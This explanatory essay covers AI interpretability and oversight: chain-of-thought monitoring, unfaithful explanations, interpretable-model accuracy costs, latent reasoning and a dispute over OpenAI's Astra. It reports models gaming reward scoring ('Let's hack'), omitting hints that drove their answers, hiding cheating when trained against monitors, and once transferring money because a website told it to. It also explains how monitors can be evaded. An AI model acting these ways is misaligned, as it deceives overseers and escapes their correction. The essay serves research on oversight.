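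Explanations also help people predict a model's behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict another model's answers to reworded yes-or-no questions, and both did better when given that model's explanations. The accuracy of a weaker predicting model rose by an average of 30 percentage points when it was given the chain of thought and by 32 when it was given a justification written after the answer. For a stronger one, both gains were about 15 points. An explanation can therefore help with prediction even if it doesn't record how the model reached its answer.

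The size of the gain depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions, and both studies used cases close to one the model had already answered. Oversight also requires predictions about untested conditions, where a rough explanation may help much less.

### Reading a plan before the model acts

Intentions matter most in systems that can act, and language models now run programs, send messages and move money. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that overseers can often catch bad intent by reading the reasoning such a model writes while it works.

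Their argument depends on how the models are built. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text one small piece at a time. For each piece, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers, and it can return to the lower layers only if the model writes something and reads it back. If a task requires enough consecutive steps, the model therefore has to write out some of its working, in what is called its chain of thought. People can normally read this text because models first learn from human writing. If serious harms such as a sophisticated cyberattack require long planning, some of the plan should appear in the chain of thought before the harm occurs.

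On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning from habit rather than need. Korbak and colleagues consider this less dependable but still useful. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in how developers scored them, and one wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, in programming tasks, monitoring software caught more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. A monitor that flags suspicious reasoning can block the action or send it to a person.

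Korbak and colleagues admit that the argument has gaps. The worst harms may not all require difficult reasoning. Even when a model must write out some of its working, the incriminating part might not appear. The opportunity to monitor reasoning is also fragile, because it depends on how developers currently train and build models. They usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and leave the chain of thought ungraded, so training puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look good. But because only the answer counts, much more of this training could lead models away from ordinary English. New designs could also move the working into latent reasoning, which a model carries out in its internal numbers without writing it down. Readable reasoning also has drawbacks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a September report that experts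 fear the design of OpenAI's Astra model will make future agents harder to monitor.

The reasoning text of 2025 models was readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the reasoning of five models on difficult questions that the models had answered correctly. Grades for legibility, which is how easily a person could follow the text, averaged 97–99.9%. Grades for coverage, which is whether the text contained every step a reader would need to reach the answer, averaged 95–99%. Neither grade measures faithfulness, so a model that adds numbers by rotating helices but writes that it carried the one would lose no marks for coverage. Emmons and colleagues also warn that their grades may overstate how easy models are to monitor.

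### Stated reasons that are not the real ones

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a suggested answer, which might be attributed to a professor or appear in a file the model should not have seen. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

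In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a detailed account was no sign of an honest one. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

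Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The percentages are imprecise, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints, though less in models trained to reason at length.

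Many researchers have trusted the text anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

The main reply is that an overseer does not need a full account of a model's reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether a model's written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were simple, such as a professor's suggestion, while others required calculation. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could use only by reasoning in writing, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed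 the steps of working it out.

In an example METR invented, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The stated source is false, but a reader can still see that the answer did not come from solving the problem. A second model, which was given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases in which a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest runs. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, presumably because an answer to a hard problem looks suspicious without a real derivation.

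These are strong results for a narrow task. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often. The detector also knew what kind of misconduct to look for. If misconduct were rare, most flags would be false alarms. For example, if one run in a thousand involved misconduct, a million runs would produce 993 correct flags and about 38,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. Korbak and colleagues note that an imprecise monitor can still be useful when little is lost by having a flagged model try again.

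Measuring detection properly is harder than it looks, because a model may give the suspect answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Fu and colleagues work out what the usual tests can establish. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be how often the suspect answer occurs without and with the hint, and let *R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁. If a monitor flags a share *T* of suspect answers when the hint is present, then its detection rate *r* for answers that the hint really caused satisfies

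max(0, (*T* + *R* − 1)/*R*) ≤ *r* ≤ min(1, *T*/*R*)

Suppose the suspect answer occurs in 20% of runs without the hint and 50% with it, and the monitor flags 70% of the hinted runs that give that answer. Then *R* is 0.6, and the true detection rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. A standard score would be the upper figure. The uncertainty disappears when *p*₀ is zero. METR roughly achieved this by choosing problems that its models could not solve unaided.

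### Explanations that persuade

An overseer who has a readable explanation may still use it badly. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran studies in which 1,626 people worked with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

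On beer reviews, the system alone was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw its recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explaining the system's preferred answer raised accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy for people to see.

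Some participants saw explanations written by a person, including arguments for wrong answers to the logic questions. These could not have been the system's real reasons, so the study tests the effect of plausible reasons more than of true ones. Participants could also read the whole review or question, so the explanation gave them little new information. An explanation seems most likely to help someone who, like the pneumonia doctors, can compare it with knowledge missing from the system's data.

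Bansal and colleagues also warn against judging explanations by whether they help people predict a system's output. The gains that Hong and Roth measured are compatible with these results, because a person can learn to predict a model's answers without getting better at noticing which ones are wrong.

### Good judgement without good reasons

Demanding explicit reasons can also mean rejecting sound judgements. The Go program AlphaGo chose moves partly by searching through possible continuations, which people can follow move by move. But it also used a neural network to estimate how promising each position was, and those estimates condensed a huge number of games into something like a feeling. Showing people a few continuations that agreed with the network might convince them that a move was good without explaining why the network rated it highly. Human masters have similar feelings, and they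 would play worse if they always had to choose the move that was easiest to justify.

People under pressure to give reasons may also invent them. An experienced adviser who doubts a plan but cannot say why might cite a weak study. If someone refutes the study, the adviser may drop the doubt, even though it came from years of watching similar plans fail. The adviser would do better to describe that experience and how often such doubts have proved right.

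This is a good objection to treating the stated reason as the whole case for a conclusion. It is weaker against the argument from untested situations, because a track record is evidence only about the kinds of case a system has already handled. KataGo had an excellent record until an opponent steered it into positions it had rarely encountered. The pneumonia networks' good record came from patients whom hospitals had already treated.

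### Rewarding reasons that look good

If overseers prefer certain reasons, developers may be tempted to train models to produce them. Suppose training rewards

result + *λ* · appearance of the reasoning

where *λ* is the weight on appearance. Two runs that take the same action for the same cause can differ in the second term if one has more acceptable text. Training can then raise the reward by changing the text and leaving the cause alone. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that training models against a monitor of their reasoning can encourage them to conceal cheating. The overseer would then see fewer bad reasons while the model went on acting on them.

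Korbak and colleagues take this risk seriously but do not rule out all such training. On a hard task, the text a model writes is part of how it works out the answer, so rewarding valid steps may improve the reasoning itself. They would accept a small loss of readability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in the model's behaviour.

Developers can also reward a model for disclosing an influence they know is present. Fu and colleagues built pairs of tasks, one with an added influence, such as a suggested answer, and one without. They trained models to describe how they used or rejected that influence. All three training methods generally improved measured detection, but the upper and lower estimates sometimes disagreed. For one small model facing suggested answers to logic problems, the score based on the upper estimate rose by 12.45 points while the score based on the lower fell by 6.22.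 Better scores therefore do not establish that monitors catch more of the real causes.

### How much of the reason is enough?

An overseer can raise an alarm after seeing only part of a model's reason. If a model writes that it will exploit a flaw in its scoring, the overseer can block the action even if the text leaves out much of what led to it.

Clearing a model of suspicion is harder, because the overseer must then rely on what the text leaves out. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never mentions one otherwise. If its text is silent, the odds that a hint influenced it fall by only a quarter. METR's detector missed 0.7% of clue use and passed 96.2% of honest runs, so a pass from it divides the odds by

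0.962 / 0.007 ≈ 137

When a monitor finds no misconduct in an AI system's written reasoning, that can therefore be strong evidence against the kinds of misconduct the monitor has been shown to catch, but it is weak evidence about other kinds, especially those that require no written reasoning.

An explanation that measurably improves predictions is good enough for predicting answers to similar cases, even if it doesn't describe the real process. An accurate description matters under new conditions, because a stated reason may match the real one only in familiar cases. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures fit its first choice but did not fit its choice when the men and women changed places.

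To repair a model, an overseer needs to know the real reason for its output, whatever explanation the law may require for the people it affects. Changing the weight on asthma corrected the logistic regression because the weight was part of the calculation, but getting a language model to write a different explanation may not change its behaviour. An overseer also needs the real reason when moving a model to a new use. A hospital that took over an insurer's pneumonia model to decide whom to admit would need to know that asthma lowered the model's estimates, which the insurer's record of accurate forecasts would not show.

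## What accuracy is lost by restricting a model to understandable features?

Requiring readable reasons sometimes means accepting a less accurate model. On the pneumonia records, the curves that doctors could inspect predicted deaths slightly better than random forests did. In medical images, discouraging models from using invisible patterns lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how both results can arise. They assume only that someone can judge each possible model acceptable or unacceptable without looking at the training data, and they leave "understandable" undefined. Under that assumption, requiring readable reasons limits developers to a smaller set of models.

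### Choosing from a smaller set

Let *H* be all the models a developer could train, and let *U* be the understandable ones among them. The risk *R*(*h*) is the probability that model *h* gets a new case wrong, and *R*₀(*H*) is the lowest risk of any model in *H*. If training picks the model *ĥ*, its risk is

*R*(*ĥ*) = *R*₀(*H*) + [*R*(*ĥ*) − *R*₀(*H*)]

The first term is the approximation error, the error that even the best model in the set makes. The second is the estimation error, which arises because the developer has limited data and may pick a model that fits chance patterns in the sample.

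A constraint can never lower the approximation error, because the best model in *U* is also in *H*. It can lower the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer chances for a bad model to fit the training data well by luck. In the standard theory, the upper limit on the estimation error is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of training examples and *d* measures the set's flexibility as the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way.

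Suppose the best understandable model gets 10% of cases wrong and the best model of any kind gets 6% wrong. Suppose also that *d* is 4 for the understandable set and 100 for the full set, and that the estimation error is exactly ½√(*d*/*m*).

| Training examples | Error with understandable models only | Error with all models |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10% + 2% = 12% | 6% + 10% = 16% |
| 10,000 | 10% + 1% = 11% | 6% + 5% = 11% |
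| 1,000,000 | 10% + 0.1% = 10.1% | 6% + 0.5% = 6.5% |

With 2,500 training examples, the constraint prevents more errors than it causes. With 10,000 it has no net effect on accuracy, and with a million it lowers accuracy by 3.6 points, close to the full gap between the two best models. The actual break-even point could be different, because the theory gives only an upper limit and a trained model may do much better.

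Scarce data are also a weaker argument for a constraint when some unrestricted model is nearly perfect. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the estimation error can then shrink faster, in proportion to *d*/*m*. In the example, *d*/*m* for the full set is 4% with 2,500 examples, so if the best unrestricted model made almost no errors, the unrestricted choice would beat the understandable one even with that little data.

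Requiring a model to be readable can also increase the computing time needed to learn it. Suppose a hospital wants a rule of the form "admit if A or B or C", where each letter stands for a short list of yes-or-no facts that must all be true. When there are many possible facts, finding a good rule of this form is infeasible, assuming that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve even for algorithms that make random choices. The same rule can be rewritten as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each saying that at least one of three facts is true. This version makes identical predictions but is harder to read, since 20 facts can produce up to 64,000 conditions. A computer can learn it efficiently, though it may need more examples.

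### Many models, similar accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her colleagues write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen et al., 2021) that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. One of their reasons is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, counts a model as accurate if its loss is at most a small amount *ε* above the lowest achievable loss. On this definition, there is a trade-off between accuracy and understandability only if none of the accurate models is understandable. Rudin and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a larger set of accurate models is more likely to include an understandable one.

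Their best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, it can require more than 130 pieces of information, and typing errors in that information have affected its results. Yet it seems to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses only a couple of facts. This shows that COMPAS was needlessly complicated, but a better complicated system might still have been more accurate than the tree.

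Rudin and colleagues claim more broadly that most methods are about equally accurate on tables of meaningful facts, such as age or the number of past strokes, and that even logistic regression is often hard to beat. In the pneumonia project, however, neural networks clearly beat logistic regression on one set of patients.

Rudin and colleagues also argue that researchers usually compare methods on a fixed set of data, while a working team can correct its data and try again. An understandable model helps the team find mistakes, as the pneumonia curves did with the heart-rate records, and correcting them can make the next model more accurate. Rudin and colleagues accept that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy, and that building an understandable model can take more work.

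Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, tested the effect of choosing features that people say they understand. Volunteers rated how well they understood the features in two data sets, one for predicting which customers would leave a phone company and one for predicting who smoked. From the ten most predictive features in each data set, the researchers kept the five that volunteers said they understood best. They compared models using these five with models using the five most predictive.

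The change in balanced accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.48 percentage points to a gain of 0.21. In the smoking data, the method replaced triglycerides (a type of blood fat) and two liver measurements with waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol. Both sets of features included age and sex. Because both kinds of model had only five features, the test shows how swapping features affects accuracy, but not how limiting their number does.

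The ratings are also a rough guide to what people can recognize. Only 54 volunteers remained after the researchers removed incomplete and very fast responses, and they might not have been people who would use such a model. They rated hearing in the left ear as the hardest feature to understand in the smoking data, probably because they did not know how to read its scale.

### Why images are harder

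Rudin's argument is stronger for tables because their columns record things people had already recognized as meaningful, such as age and past strokes. In images and audio, a single pixel or a fraction of a second of sound means little by itself, so a model has to construct its own features from many of them.

The argument from many accurate models can then fail, as it does in the toy model of faint signals. There, a classifier can be more accurate than the one strong feature only by using the faint ones. Thousands of classifiers may do this, but none of them satisfies the constraint if people cannot perceive the faint features.

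Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have an advantage on images, sound and text, but they say researchers have designed understandable networks that match the accuracy of ordinary ones, even on difficult image collections. For images, however, they no longer require that a person be able to follow the whole calculation. They accept networks that compare an image with stored examples or that separate different concepts internally.

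A network that classifies images by comparing them with earlier photographs might show that it matched a bird's beak with the beak in one of them. A person can recognize that reason, but the match may depend on a texture nobody can see. The evidence from images therefore shows only that a network can be accurate while letting people see some of its intermediate steps, which is a weaker claim than the evidence from tables supports.

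Fazelpour adds that a less accurate model need not lead to worse decisions. Some philosophers argue that accuracy should take priority in medicine, and others that fair procedure can justify a less accurate model for allocating scarce resources. Both positions tend to assume that a less accurate model will also do worse in use. The asthma rule shows why this can be wrong, since it was accurate on hospital records but dangerous for deciding admissions.

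### Deciding from named concepts

Concept bottleneck models are an attempt to make networks for images and other raw data use recognizable features. Koh and colleagues introduced them in 2020. The model works in two steps:

*x* → *c* → *y*

A concept bottleneck model first turns the input into scores for named concepts, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. A model that grades damage in knee X-rays, for example, might score "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint" before giving a grade. Developers need training images labeled with both the concepts and the answer. If the second step is a weighted sum, a doctor can see how much each concept contributed and change a score that looks wrong.

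How much accuracy a model loses depends on its list of concepts. The model must give two X-rays with the same concept scores the same grade, so if the list omits something important, the model cannot use it. This is approximation error, which comes from the limits of what the model can represent, so more data won't remove it.

Sources differ on whether the 2020 design loses accuracy. Rudin and colleagues list it among the methods that make image models easier to understand without losing accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers loosened the bottleneck to recover accuracy, which suggests that the strict version lost some.

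When restricting a model to understandable concepts appears not to reduce its accuracy, the model may be using information that the concepts' names don't describe. Concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and small differences between them can carry this extra information. Researchers call this concept leakage. Ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of input, but ten scores with two decimal places can distinguish about 10²⁰. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a score labelled "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender. Changing that score would affect the output exactly as the model's arithmetic predicts, but a person reading the label would misunderstand the reason.

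Koh and colleagues countered leakage by training the second step on the correct concept labels instead of the first step's scores. The second step then cannot learn a hidden code, but it is also not trained on the imperfect scores it will receive in use.

### Concepts in a language model

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied a looser version of this design to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The company trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, according to its release notice, *Steerling-8B* (2026).

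Just before it chooses a word, the model has a list of internal numbers *h*. The researchers split this list into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The first part, *k*, is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts. The second, *u*, is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without names. The last, *ε*, is whatever remains. The score for each possible next word is the exact sum of the contributions from these parts. The researchers limited each prediction to at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

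Since *ε* contains everything the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original *h*. The model can therefore still use almost any information an ordinary model could. Training only discourages it from relying on *ε*, partly by randomly removing *ε*.

Madsen and colleagues trained language models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that is the same at every scale. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a constraint that forbids so little should not reduce performance much. The full model also did slightly worse than predicted from the small ones, with a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.61.

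In a stricter test, Madsen and colleagues removed *ε* altogether from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a short passage, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. They considered the loss too large and kept *ε*. The model without *ε* could still use unnamed concepts, so a rule allowing only named ones might have lowered accuracy further.

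In the full model, named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the contributions to each word's score. Because this figure includes the unnamed concepts, it doesn't measure the share that people can recognize. The network that computes *h* is also an ordinary one, so a person may see that a concept contributed without understanding how the model detected it.

Another experiment shows why accuracy is a poor test of whether a model's concepts still match their names. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels. They kept doing this half the time in one run and gradually stopped in another. Both models performed equally well on language tests. But another language model also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words most strongly associated with each concept matched its name. The first run scored about 3.7 and the second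 about 2.6.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests, while six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different training data, and most had a different basic design. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but it can't show how much the layer reduced accuracy.

The extra parameters matter mainly in small models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several tiny language models built on the same base. The ordinary version has 4.21 million parameters, a concept bottleneck version 4.92 million, and a version modelled on Steerling 6.07 million. In Steerling-8B itself, the concept layer makes up only about 4% of the parameters.

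### Networks with few connections

Naming concepts near the output leaves the rest of the network unexplained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole calculation easier to follow. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights, which determine the strength of connections, to zero and kept only the largest in each part of the network. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand.

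To measure how easy the models were to follow, the researchers used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or group of connected units, that could still do it well. They fixed every other unit at its average value so that it could not contribute. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's units severely damaged performance, which confirms that the model needed them.

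A person can follow every step of one circuit for closing quotations, which has just 12 units and 9 connections. An early layer detects the opening quotation mark and records whether it is single or double. A later layer finds that mark's position and copies its type to the end of the text.

Understanding another circuit let the researchers predict a failure. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. This happened in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

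Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, the researchers could not keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

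The detailed evidence also comes from easy cases, three simple-looking circuits that each took the researchers about a day to work through. In harder tasks, units often did several jobs at once. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in ordinary transformers. This is progress in understanding these models, but it does not make them more efficient.

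Developers might avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the ordinary model and training a sparse one alongside it as a guide. Gao and colleagues learned to translate between the internal numbers of two such models. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. As with the pneumonia rules, the readable model may capture only part of what the other model does.

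### Costs by kind of data

Developers working with tabular data can often try an understandable model first and measure how much accuracy they lose. For images and text, the loss depends heavily on how much of the calculation people must be able to follow.

| Data | Constraint | Measured cost | Is the comparison like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and smoking tables | Five well-understood features instead of the five most predictive | From a 1.48-point loss to a 0.21-point gain | Yes for swapping features, but neither model was unrestricted |
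| Pneumonia records | Curves and pairs of facts that doctors can inspect | None compared with random forests | Yes, but without a neural network |
| Criminal records | A very small decision tree instead of COMPAS | No apparent loss | No, the systems differ in inputs and development |
| Medical images | Training that discourages invisible patterns | 2 to 12 points on ordinary images | Yes, but the remaining features need not be recognizable |
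| Text, about 1.5 billion parameters | Named and unnamed concepts only, with no remainder | About 5 points on HellaSwag | Yes, but unnamed concepts remain |
| Text, 8 billion parameters | A concept layer with a remainder | Average of 51.6%, against 48.2–67.3% for other models | No, the models differ in data, computing power and often design |
| Python code | Nearly all weights set to zero | 100 to 1,000 times more computing power | Similar ability, but very different amounts of computing power |

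## What is lost by keeping a language model's reasoning readable?

Requiring readable reasoning limits how a language model carries results from one step to the next, whereas restricting it to understandable features limits what it can use in its calculations. The model has to put its results into words, which takes time and leaves out most of its internal state. Developers could save computing power by letting models skip the words, but overseers would then have less to read when checking for bad plans. In September 2026, reports that OpenAI had moved toward this approach with its model GPT-6 Astra started a public dispute.

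### How little fits into a word

Language models write in tokens. If a model chooses each token from a list of 100,000, a token conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits of information. Just before choosing, the model might hold 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in all. The token can carry only about one part in 4,000 of that.

These figures exaggerate the loss. Many of the bits may be redundant, and the model doesn't discard the rest when it writes. As it works on the next token, each layer can look up what the layers beneath it computed for earlier ones. But since results from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the written token, a model with *D* layers can take at most *D* steps in a row before it must write something. A task that needs *S* steps in a row therefore requires *n* tokens, where

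*n* ≥ *S*/*D*

For example, a model with 60 layers needs at least 200 tokens to carry out a chain of 12,000 steps. A model that writes ordinary prose will usually need more, because many of its words don't contribute to the calculation.

### Reasoning without words

In 2024 Hao and colleagues tried a form of latent reasoning that skips choosing a token. They fed the top layer's numbers straight back into the bottom layer, as if they were the next token, and repeated this several times before the model wrote its answer. This removes the limit above, and a reader sees only the answer.

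Hao and colleagues compared latent reasoning with written reasoning in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Latent reasoning was less accurate on school mathematics problems (34% against 43%) but more accurate on a logic task that required planning (97% against 78%). It took about a third as many steps on both. Reasoning in words can therefore reduce accuracy on some tasks, but we can't tell from such an old, small model how much current ones would gain from latent reasoning.

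Recurrent depth is a milder change. The model passes its numbers through the same block of layers several times before it chooses a token. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer. If it has *a* layers before the block, *b* layers in it and *c* layers after it, and makes *r* passes through the block, its depth is

*D* = *a* + *rb* + *c*

Suppose *a* and *c* are 10 and *b* is 40.

| Passes through the block | Depth | Fewest tokens for 12,000 steps in a row |
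|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 |
| 4 | 180 | 67 |

The extra passes reuse the same weights, so the model gets deeper without getting larger. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says the commercial appeal is better performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Each pass still takes computing time, so any saving has to come from a smaller model or fewer tokens.

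A looped model must still write a token after a fixed number of passes, so it produces some readable text during a long task. A model using the method Hao and colleagues tried could in principle work through a long plan without writing any text.

### What readable text has cost in training

In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that keeping a model's reasoning readable can slightly reduce its performance. Its researchers had found that training a model mainly for correct answers led it to mix languages in its reasoning, so when they trained DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores. The researchers accepted the loss because people found the text easier to read.

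A text could earn that reward by being in one language and still be confusing or leave out most of the working. Emmons and colleagues check for both problems by grading legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. Legibility depends partly on whether the text is in the language of the question, while coverage depends only on whether all the necessary steps are there. A complete solution in the wrong language could therefore score 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility.

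Emmons and colleagues tested the grading model by damaging good reasoning in known ways. When they encoded the text or rewrote it in an invented language, legibility fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they deleted important steps, coverage fell, but the remaining text often kept its legibility grade. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, although it occasionally switched to Chinese. The researchers intended the grades as an early warning. If a model began to solve hard problems without writing out the steps, its coverage should fall even if every sentence remained clear.

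In an older, more ambitious experiment, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models to solve school mathematics problems in a way that people could check for errors. They called the method prover-verifier games. A large model learned to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, an opponent learned to write convincing wrong ones, and the smaller model kept learning to tell them apart. As training went on, people with limited time also got better at judging the large model's correct solutions. But the large model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. It had to satisfy a weak checker as well as find the answer, which is much more demanding than keeping to one language.

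### Using a smaller model that thinks longer

Keeping reasoning readable can also take more computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 kinds of test in 24 settings. Some tests change the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can identify why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify which one the model followed. The rest check whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

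The main score combines two kinds of success:

score = (share of cases that the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

Monitors were scored by multiplying the share of problem cases they caught by the share of harmless cases they cleared, so a monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score 0. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Extra time to think also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning. Readability varied by task, however, and monitors did very badly on one that tested whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

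Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. To see how this depended on model size, OpenAI trained a family of models using amounts of computing power that differed a hundredfold in the first stage, then gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and programming. A smaller model that reasoned at length was often about as capable as a large one that reasoned briefly, and much easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawbacks of using the smaller model, including more computing power per answer and a slight loss of ability, a "monitorability tax".

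OpenAI's summary gives no single figure for the tax, but a rough calculation shows where it comes from. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 200 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens therefore needs about 400 trillion operations, while one with 50 billion parameters that writes 6,000 tokens needs about 600 trillion, or 50% more. The user may also have to wait longer for the answer, which OpenAI did not consider.

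OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the comparison. The models were also tested on the kinds of tasks they had been trained for, and the smaller model might lose more ability on unfamiliar ones.

A developer could limit the tax to answers that need closer inspection by asking the model follow-up questions about only those answers. OpenAI tested this kind of question, such as whether the model had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote in response. Monitoring improved, especially when the original reasoning was short, but it improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply. These results are preliminary.

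### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, which it was about to release. According to Hashim, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that such a step, if confirmed, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of AI, responded with an expletive.

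Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He added that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post.

According to the formula, doubling a model's depth halves the minimum number of tokens it must write. If a task forced GPT-4 to write at least 200 tokens, a model twice as deep would need at least 100 for the same chain of steps. Astra should therefore still have to write down much of its working on long tasks. This is a good argument against the claim that Astra reasons entirely in its internal numbers. It is a weaker argument against the claim that Astra is harder to monitor, because depth measures how many steps a model can take before writing, not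 how much it achieves in each step.

OpenAI's own tests support the weaker charge. According to the system card, the safety report released with Astra, the model did worse than earlier models on the company's standard monitorability tests. When Astra misbehaved, its written reasoning contained less evidence of it.

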